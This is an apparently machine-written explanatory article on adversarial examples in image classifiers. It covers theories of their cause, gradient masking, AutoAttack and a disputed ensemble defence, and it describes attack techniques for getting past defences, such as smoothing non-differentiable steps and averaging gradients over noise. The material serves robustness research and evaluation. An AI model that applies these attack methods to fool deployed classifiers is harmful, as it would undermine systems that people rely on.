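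In their experiments, the boundary tilted because of overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training set. They replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise and trained linear classifiers on the result. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the classifier still relied on the right half of the image, and an attacker needed large, obvious changes to fool it. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every training image, including the meaningless ones, and its boundary tilted almost as far as possible. It could then be fooled by barely visible, noise-like changes, much like the one that made GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon. Both classifiers were linear and had the same number of inputs.

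It is less clear whether the same thing happens in deep networks. Tanay and Griffin offer it as a hypothesis, and *The dimpled Manifold Model* points out that their mathematics covers only linear classifiers. Classifiers also often agree on the same wrong digit, which is hard to explain by overfitting, since one would expect different networks to learn different accidental patterns. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

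### Must every classifier have errors nearby?

Both accounts concern how particular classifiers use their inputs. In 2018, two groups tried to show from geometry alone that, for certain kinds of data, every classifier is vulnerable. They relied on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, any set that takes up a sizable fraction of the space is close to nearly every point in it. If the images that a classifier gets wrong form such a set, most of the images it gets right are close to one it gets wrong.

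Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem in *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on. In 500 dimensions, a trained neural network made no errors on 20 million random points. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere, and so never changed the true label, still found errors at an average Euclidean distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

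"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies, so for 99% accuracy it is 2.33. The proof uses the fact that errors are farthest from a typical point when they form a round cap around one pole. On a three-dimensional sphere, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts 98% of the way from the centre to the pole. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface is close to the equator, and a cap covering the same share starts only about 10% of the way to the pole. A typical point is then about a tenth of the radius from an error.

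The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with a structure well suited to the spheres, using a constant supply of new points. It learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. On this problem, a classifier can become substantially more robust only by making fewer errors.

Real images do not lie evenly on a sphere. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) considered the cube of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. They assumed that the images of a class are not packed too densely into any part of it. Let U be the highest density of the class, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, then with probability at least

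1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

a random image of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε.

For ε = 10, a small distance for an ImageNet image, the subtracted term is about U × 10⁻²⁷⁵, so the formula guarantees near certainty only if U is far below 10²⁷⁵. If just 1,000 of the 150,528 pixel values always stay within half of their range, U is at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, and the formula guarantees nothing. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs also tend to have similar values, which raises U by concentrating the images in a small part of the cube.

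The same formula holds for the infinity norm but is much weaker there. At ε = 8/255, the subtracted term is about 5U, and since U is at least 1, the result is always negative. The proof is only partly to blame, because some classifiers would be hard to attack at this budget. Suppose a classifier labels images by whether one pixel's value is above 0.5. If images were spread evenly over the cube, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could change the label of only about 6% of them, however many other pixels there were.

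Shafahi and colleagues also separated the effect of pixel count from that of image complexity. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best possible robustness stays the same if the Euclidean budget grows in proportion to the image's width. Ordinary training produced more vulnerable classifiers for the larger digits, which they attribute to the training. CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable than classifiers for 56 × 56 digits, even after adversarial training, although the two kinds of image have similar numbers of values (3,072 and 3,136). They attribute much of this difference to CIFAR-10's more varied images, and call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

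Measurements can partly answer whether concentration explains the vulnerability of image classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues found a region that contains 1% of MNIST digits and is an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows much more robustness than the network had.

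Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general version of this test in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They looked for a set containing about 5% of CIFAR-10 images, roughly the error rate of a good classifier at the time, with as few other images as possible within 8/255 of it. The best set they found and the images within 8/255 of it made up about 18% of all the images. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓ_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) reduced this to 6.3% by dividing the space with flat boundaries, choosing directions in which the images vary strongly. Concentration alone therefore doesn't rule out a classifier with a 5% error rate that is right throughout the ball around almost 94% of images.

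This is strong evidence that concentration is not the main reason CIFAR-10 classifiers are vulnerable. A textbook account, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), likewise treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classifiers are impossible. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are packed into a small part of the space, except in trivial cases such as always answering "dog" when 95% of the images are dogs. Human vision copes well with small changes to natural images, which suggests that they are packed this way.

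However, the measurements do not provide a robust classifier. They also ignore the labels, which *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues are essential for finding the true limit. The chosen set of errors can be anywhere, including places where a trained classifier would be unlikely to make mistakes. Prescott and colleagues define their robust classifier as one that gives the true label everywhere outside that set, and leave open whether any training method could learn it.

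## Why do trained networks depend on patterns people cannot see?

The concentration results do not rule out a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, yet ordinary training does not produce one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes this to the training objective, because a network can lower its loss by using any pattern that helps predict the label. Some of these patterns in photographs are too faint for people to see, and a small change to the pixels can reverse them. On this account, a network responds to such a change because it uses evidence that works well on ordinary photographs, not because it is malfunctioning.

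### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

A feature, in this framework, is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

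E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has changed every image in the worst allowed way:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature is positively correlated with the correct label on natural images, but an attacker can make that correlation negative, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

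A modified version of the two-value example of boundary tilting shows this. The first value is still 0.2 in one class and 0.8 in the other, but the second is now 0.499 in one class and 0.501 in the other. Each value alone identifies the class perfectly, and the scaled features (x₁ − 0.5)/0.3 and (x₂ − 0.5)/0.001 both have a usefulness of 1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reduce the first feature's usefulness to about 0.9 and the second's to about −30, and a change of one brightness level is enough to make the second negative.

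Weighting the second value heavily also improves accuracy. Suppose that both values vary within each class, each with a standard deviation one third of the distance from its class average to the midpoint. The two values are then equally informative. Ilyas and colleagues analysed problems of this kind with normally distributed values, for which the most accurate classifier gives each value a weight of μ/σ², where μ is the class average's distance from the midpoint and σ² is the variance. The weights are 0.3/0.1² = 30 for the first value and 0.001/0.00033² ≈ 9,000 for the second. This classifier needs such weights to make full use of the evidence, although Tanay and Griffin attributed them to overfitting. Adversarial training with a Euclidean budget acts roughly as if every value had some extra variance. If that extra variance is 0.01², the first weight barely changes and the second falls to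 about 10.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Run 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network assign the target class, keeping the Euclidean norm of the change at or below 0.5.
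4. Store the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images alone.
6. Test it on the unaltered test images with their true labels.

A Euclidean change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about 2.3 brightness levels, so people still see the original object. In one version the target class was random, and in the other it was always the next class in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". The researchers repeated both versions with a Euclidean budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones.

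| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. A network that had learned from what people see in those pictures would label the birds in the test set "cat". The new CIFAR-10 network gave the next class for 16.2% of test images but the true class for 43.7%. It must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

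When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to compute the changes, the result was the opposite. The new network gave the true class for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. A robust network does not respond to faint patterns, so the changes contained little that a new network could use.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile patterns from the training data. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen photograph and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented the two similarly. They gave the adjusted photograph the training image's label. Ordinary training on these photographs gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.25, while ordinary training on the original images gave 4.5% robust accuracy. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data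 rather than the training method.

### Objections and replies

The journal Distill published six invited comments on the experiment, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical commentators independently reproduced the relabelling result.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether some visible evidence had slipped into the altered images. If the labels are random, visible features start out uncorrelated with them, so even a slight push towards the target class creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set for random targets, more than twice the rate of guessing, but only 6.8% for next-class targets. The original random-target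 results therefore overstate how much networks learn from patterns people cannot see, but the next-class results still hold.

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that not every adversarial example contains useful features. He changed the attack so that each step pushed one network towards the target class and ten others towards the true class. At 8/255 in the infinity norm, the resulting images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Images made with ordinary projected gradient descent fooled a fresh network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the non-transferring images learned nothing useful from the changes, and gave the true class for 2.5% of test images and the next class for 75.9%.

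Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no fragile patterns. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A neural network was robust after one pass through the data, but after it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to change its answer on almost every test image.

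In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept both results. They say they never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing the bugs will not remove the vulnerability as long as useful but fragile features remain. The evidence supports this claim, which is weaker than the title of the original paper suggests.

A third commentator, Eric Wallace, found that networks can also learn to classify real test images from another network's ordinary mistakes, or from its answers on unrelated pictures. Learning from labels that look wrong is therefore not unique to adversarial changes. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network is still learning useful features from the old one. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass "frog", a new network can learn the same association, which helps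 it recognize real frogs.

The original experiments all used the Euclidean norm. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class version with standard infinity-norm attacks at 8/255, the new network predicted the true class for 23.7% of test images and the next class for 40.4%. Visible content had more influence than in the original experiment. But 23.7% is far above the 2.5% obtained with the non-transferring examples, so infinity-norm attacks exploit useful features too.

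### More features than dimensions

Non-robust features are patterns in the data, while a second account concerns how a network stores features of any kind, robust or not. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with n activations has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more than n features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active at a time, as in most natural images.

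Suppose a layer with two numbers stores five features, "cat", "dog", "frog", "ship" and "truck", as arrows of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. The network multiplies each arrow by the amount of evidence for its class and adds up the results. It then scores each class by how far the sum extends along that class's arrow. One unit of "frog" evidence adds 1 to the frog score, but it also adds 0.31 to the dog score, because the two arrows are neighbours, and subtracts 0.81 from the cat score.

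An image with 0.5 units of cat evidence and 0.4 of dog evidence gets a cat score of 0.62 and a dog score of 0.55, so the network answers "cat". If we add 0.1 units of frog evidence and change nothing else, the cat score falls to 0.54 and the dog score rises to 0.59. The network now answers "dog", although the image still contains more cat evidence than dog evidence and hardly any frog evidence. With five dimensions and arrows at right angles, the same change would have affected only the frog score.

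Real networks can suppress slight overlaps by ignoring activations below a threshold. An attacker can get past the threshold by raising many overlapping features at once. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target by 0.5. Small changes add up as they do in the linear argument, but across features inside the network instead of pixels.

### Experiments on superposition

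*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. Gorton and Lewis used a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and tries to reconstruct all 100. The network packs in more features when they are rarer in the data. They trained 30 such networks, varying the share of active features from 100% down to 10%, and attacked each with a Euclidean budget of 10% of the average input's norm. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs.

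Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment and found that adversarial training made the toy networks store fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much without it. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that robustness depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

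Nobody can count the features in a real image network directly, so the evidence for ResNet-18 comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The autoencoder should make larger errors when more features overlap, and it made smaller errors on adversarially trained ResNet-18s than on an ordinary one. Attacked images also activated more of these directions. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active directions rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method.

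These measurements are consistent with superposition causing adversarial vulnerability, but they are weaker evidence than the toy-model results, because activations that varied in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis could not reduce superposition in a real network and test whether the network became more robust, so they do not know how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

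Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper first released in October 2025, worked out which attack superposition should produce. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the class with the most evidence is the true label. The most efficient way to move the answer from class j to class k changes each input i in proportion to

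vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores input i, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions along which it reads the two classes. In the five-arrow example, an attack from "cat" to "dog" should change the frog and truck inputs by 1.12 and −1.12 for every 0.69 added to dog and taken from cat. Most of the attack goes into classes that have nothing to do with the answer.

Projected gradient descent found attacks on trained networks that pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. Superposition is therefore sufficient for vulnerability in this task. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary, and simple classifiers can be vulnerable without it. The logistic regression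 model that got 99% of altered 3s and 7s wrong has no hidden layer in which features could be superposed.

They also tested vision transformers, a type of image network, with a narrow layer inserted before the class scores. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of an attack on the uninvolved classes was 0.89 when this layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional networks had a clean accuracy of only 59%, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional ones, so the account works best on networks that are too inaccurate for most uses. However, strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 without an inserted layer, by making the network use fewer of its dimensions.

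### How the two accounts fit together

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts. Adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. Elimadi used the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis, but multiplied 30 of the 100 inputs by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

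The result is clean largely because of the set-up. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average input's norm, and most of that norm comes from the strong features. The budget was therefore roughly 1, about five times the largest value a weak feature can take, so a network that kept the weak features would gain little from them under attack. The task was also reconstruction, with no labels for a feature to predict. The experiment shows how the two accounts could fit together, but not that image classifiers work this way.

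For the best-known facts about adversarial examples, the accounts make similar predictions for different reasons:

| Observation | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks transfer between networks | Networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data | Networks arrange their features in similar ways |
| Changes look like noise | The patterns are real, but people cannot interpret them | Each change pushes many unrelated features at once |
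| Adversarial training costs accuracy | The network gives up useful evidence | The network has room for fewer features |

Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images. The kinds that learned the most were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples fit this pattern, since they did not transfer to other networks and a new network trained on them learned nothing.

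Shared patterns alone do not explain the results of toy experiments by Stevinson and colleagues. All their networks solved the same task with the same inputs, but attacks transferred only 5% of the time when the inputs varied independently. When the inputs were strongly correlated, every network learned nearly the same arrangement of features, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Superposition explains more about the noise-like appearance, because it predicts which unrelated classes an attack will affect. In one of the vision transformers, a change that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". Both accounts imply that an attacker has to alter visible content to fool a robust network, and Qin and colleagues did see parts of other objects in the images that fooled their robust network.

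The accounts do disagree about whether arranging features better would help. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature can be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and is fragile otherwise. Ilyas and colleagues argue that fragility depends on the data and the attacker's budget, so a value that is 0.499 in one class and 0.501 in the other is easy to reverse however a network stores it. The toy task could not reveal this difference, because an attacker who reversed a feature there would usually have changed the true label as well.

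The relabelling result also fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation better. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered images contain overlapping combinations of useful features, but did not test this.

### Do single-purpose neurons count against superposition?

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from neurons (the individual numbers in a layer's activations) that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, the image network in the panda example.

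In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence and that flaws in the network's design caused most of the mixing. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, make 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The same article quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

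Results for language models suggest something similar. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, call neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable. One of those colleagues, Owen Lewis, also co-wrote the superposition paper on adversarial examples. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and objects that larger models need more neurons for each word fragment, though a smaller share of their total.

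If each neuron in a layer represented only one feature, the features would lie along separate axes and not overlap. That would weaken the suggestion that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, especially for image networks, where Cammarata's evidence applies directly. It would not affect the relabelling experiment, which does not depend on how networks store features.

This evidence counts only weakly against the superposition account, for two reasons. First, features can overlap between layers even if each neuron represents only one feature. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers, and 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 512 dimensions. Second, the account predicts that overlap causes little trouble on ordinary inputs, so a low rate of mixing there is not evidence against it. Attacking Cammarata's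 improved version of InceptionV1 would be a better test. If it is as easy to fool as the original, mixed neurons did not cause the original to misclassify the panda as a gibbon.

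## How is robustness tested, and how robust are the best classifiers?

Testers usually estimate robust accuracy by attacking every test image and counting the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that image, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better attack may lower. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% under twenty steps of projected gradient descent and now scores 44.04% on RobustBench.

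### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Other defences have lost far more than a point or two, often because of gradient masking. A classifier masks its gradients if it has adversarial examples nearby but its gradient does not point towards them. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, call this one of the most common reasons why defences look effective and are later broken.

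A change that adds no robustness can still mask gradients. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and its raw score for the correct one is higher by 5. After rescaling, the correct class gets 0.993, and the loss still rises noticeably if an attacker narrows the gap. If all the raw scores are multiplied by 100, the network still gives every image the same label, so it has the same adversarial examples. But the gap is now 500, and the rescaled score of the wrong class is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds to 0. The gradient is then exactly 0, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow.

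*REGroup* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of masked gradient: vanishing, as in this example; shattered, when the classifier includes a step with no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression; and stochastic, when the classifier adds random noise. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that masking gradients stops the usual attacks without making the classifier robust. According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of the nine defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on gradient masking.

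Attackers can get around all three obstacles. If the gradient vanishes, they choose a loss that does not flatten out. If a step in the classifier has no useful gradient, they run the classifier unchanged but use a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient. If the classifier is random, they average the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. They can also craft the images on a similar classifier with better gradients, or use an attack that needs no gradients.

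The need for this treatment is not always obvious. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking in a network where every step has an ordinary gradient. One simple check is to raise the budget to 1 (255/255), so that the ball contains every valid image and a competent attack should reduce accuracy to 0%. An attack that fails this check is not a reliable test of robustness at 8/255. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial attacks to voting, one iterative attack still left a small network with 16% accuracy at 255/255.

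### AutoAttack and its blind spots

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test with fixed settings, so that testers could not weaken an evaluation by choosing bad ones. It consists of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

1. APGD-CE is projected gradient descent on the usual loss, with a step size that shrinks when progress stalls.
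2. APGD-T aims at the wrong classes one at a time. Its loss divides the gap between two raw scores by the spread among the top scores, so multiplying every score by 100 makes no difference.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. Like DeepFool, it treats the network as linear near the current image.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps a change if the scores move towards an error.

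AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples, especially if a defence has an unusual design. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy any known attack has achieved, and flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. One flagged network keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but more restarts of Square Attack, together with APGD-CE, reduced it to 7.40%. Another defence adds an unusual block to an existing robust network. Its accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers attacked it with images crafted on the original network.

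Some researchers now design their own attack along with the defence. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a classifier that compares an image's internal representation with a prototype for each class, and adjusts the prototypes according to its first guess at the class. A tiny change to the image can switch the guess and move the prototypes abruptly. Wang warns that a naive test would give a false sense of security, and also attacks several substitute models.

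### The dispute over a multi-resolution ensemble

A recent dispute shows that both a defence and an attack can look stronger than they are. In August 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence and reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. The defence copies an image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and feeds the copies to a network with extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers. A rule called CrossMax then adjusts these classifiers' scores and keeps the third-highest for each class, so one or two extreme scores cannot decide the answer.

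The defence also seemed to have useful gradients. When an attacker altered a blank image to raise the classifier's score for "cat", cat-like features appeared, as they do with many adversarially trained networks.

In November 2024 Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported an attack that reduced the defence's robust accuracy to nearly zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found a bug in the attack. It ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the output of the last, and the code limited the change to each pixel value to 8/255 per round instead of 8/255 in total. The total change could therefore reach 160/255. In Fort's reproduction it reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four.

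The attackers acknowledged the error. In their revised paper, Zhang and colleagues keep the total change within 8/255 and add results from a second group, which had tested the defence independently. They show how accuracy fell as they adapted the attack:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 steps of projected gradient descent | 54.0% | 34.6% |
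| Same, crafted on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and the second group's | 10.9% | 13.6% |

AutoAttack had overstated the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 50 points, though the original "near zero" figure was also wrong. The corrected figures come from 100 test images per dataset and vary by a couple of points between runs. In a preliminary test with a correctly limited attack, Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. That result is less than half of the 48% first reported, and it does not contradict the 13.6% because the test used a stronger version of the defence, built on all 54 layers of a network.

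An existing test would have exposed the weak evaluation without any new attack. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, then checks whether the attack finds it. The attack from the defence's original evaluation found it only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also recommend saving the attacked images to disk and scoring them with a separate program, to guard against bugs like their own.

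### Training on the worst case

Apart from adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues write, purely empirical defences of this kind have all ended up broken. Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Computing the maximum exactly is impractical, so the training program approximates it with an attack. For each batch of images, it typically runs ten steps of projected gradient descent against the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. As the weights change, old attacks stop working and the program has to find new ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such a training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

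A popular variant called TRADES adds the loss on the original image to a penalty, weighted by a number β, for giving different scores to the original and the attacked image. Raising β usually increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy, but beyond some point robustness stops improving. When Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 3 to 6 for a CIFAR-10 network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, its clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07% and its robust accuracy fell from 71.31% to 70.69%.

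Adversarially trained networks also overfit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) plots the robust accuracy of a small network during training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on attacked test images peaked just after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell substantially, even as accuracy on attacked training images kept improving.

More images help a great deal, and image generators can supply them. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Wu and colleagues took 50 million synthetic images that another team had generated and trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images:

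| Synthetic share of training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40 steps of projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Synthetic images improved both accuracies by about 17 points, and the real photographs added little. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy from robustness in the first row is therefore due to a shortage of data.

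### The highest robust accuracies

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top entry on RobustBench is a network from Bartoldson and colleagues with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. For a time it ranked second to a version of the same network with MeanSparse, a small added step that suppresses minor variations of the activations around their average. That version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, and the benchmark study *VanillaBench* still called it the most robust model in July 2026. However, attacks that replaced the added step with a smooth approximation have since lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. Two other MeanSparse entries, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, lost 2.5 to 3.1 points in the same way.

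The highest AutoAttack result without such a correction is 74.97%, from a larger transformer that Wu and colleagues trained. RobustBench does not list this network, so fewer people may have tried to break it. But it is a standard transformer with no added defensive step, so there is less reason to suspect masked gradients.

| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
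| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

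The ImageNet figure, from *VanillaBench*, is an AutoAttack result for another MeanSparse network, so it may also be two or three points too high. In July 2026 the most recent model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so progress there has slowed, or at least researchers submit less to it.

All these figures are averages, so they don't show how fragile the worst cases are. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, created such cases deliberately. They selected 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images that seemed close to a boundary between classes and gave each the label of the most plausible wrong class. After adversarial training, they took the mislabeled images for which the network had learned the wrong label and tried to make it predict the correct class with a change of at most 8/255. This worked for 91.10% of them, while an ordinary attack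 succeeded on 36.82% of the test images that the network had classified correctly.

The comparison is less alarming than it appears from the numbers. The planted images still look like their true class and lie among correctly labelled images of that class, so it is not surprising that a small change restores the true label. The result is better evidence of how a network handles mislabelled training images than of how it performs on new photographs.

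### Would more computing power be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far adversarial training could go on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets, a family of networks common in this research, with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator set-ups of different quality. They then fitted a formula to the results:

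L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss on test images, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. They fitted the main constants to 40 runs on the best images, and the effect of image quality to runs on three other sets. The formula predicted the losses well on two more sets that were not used in the fit.

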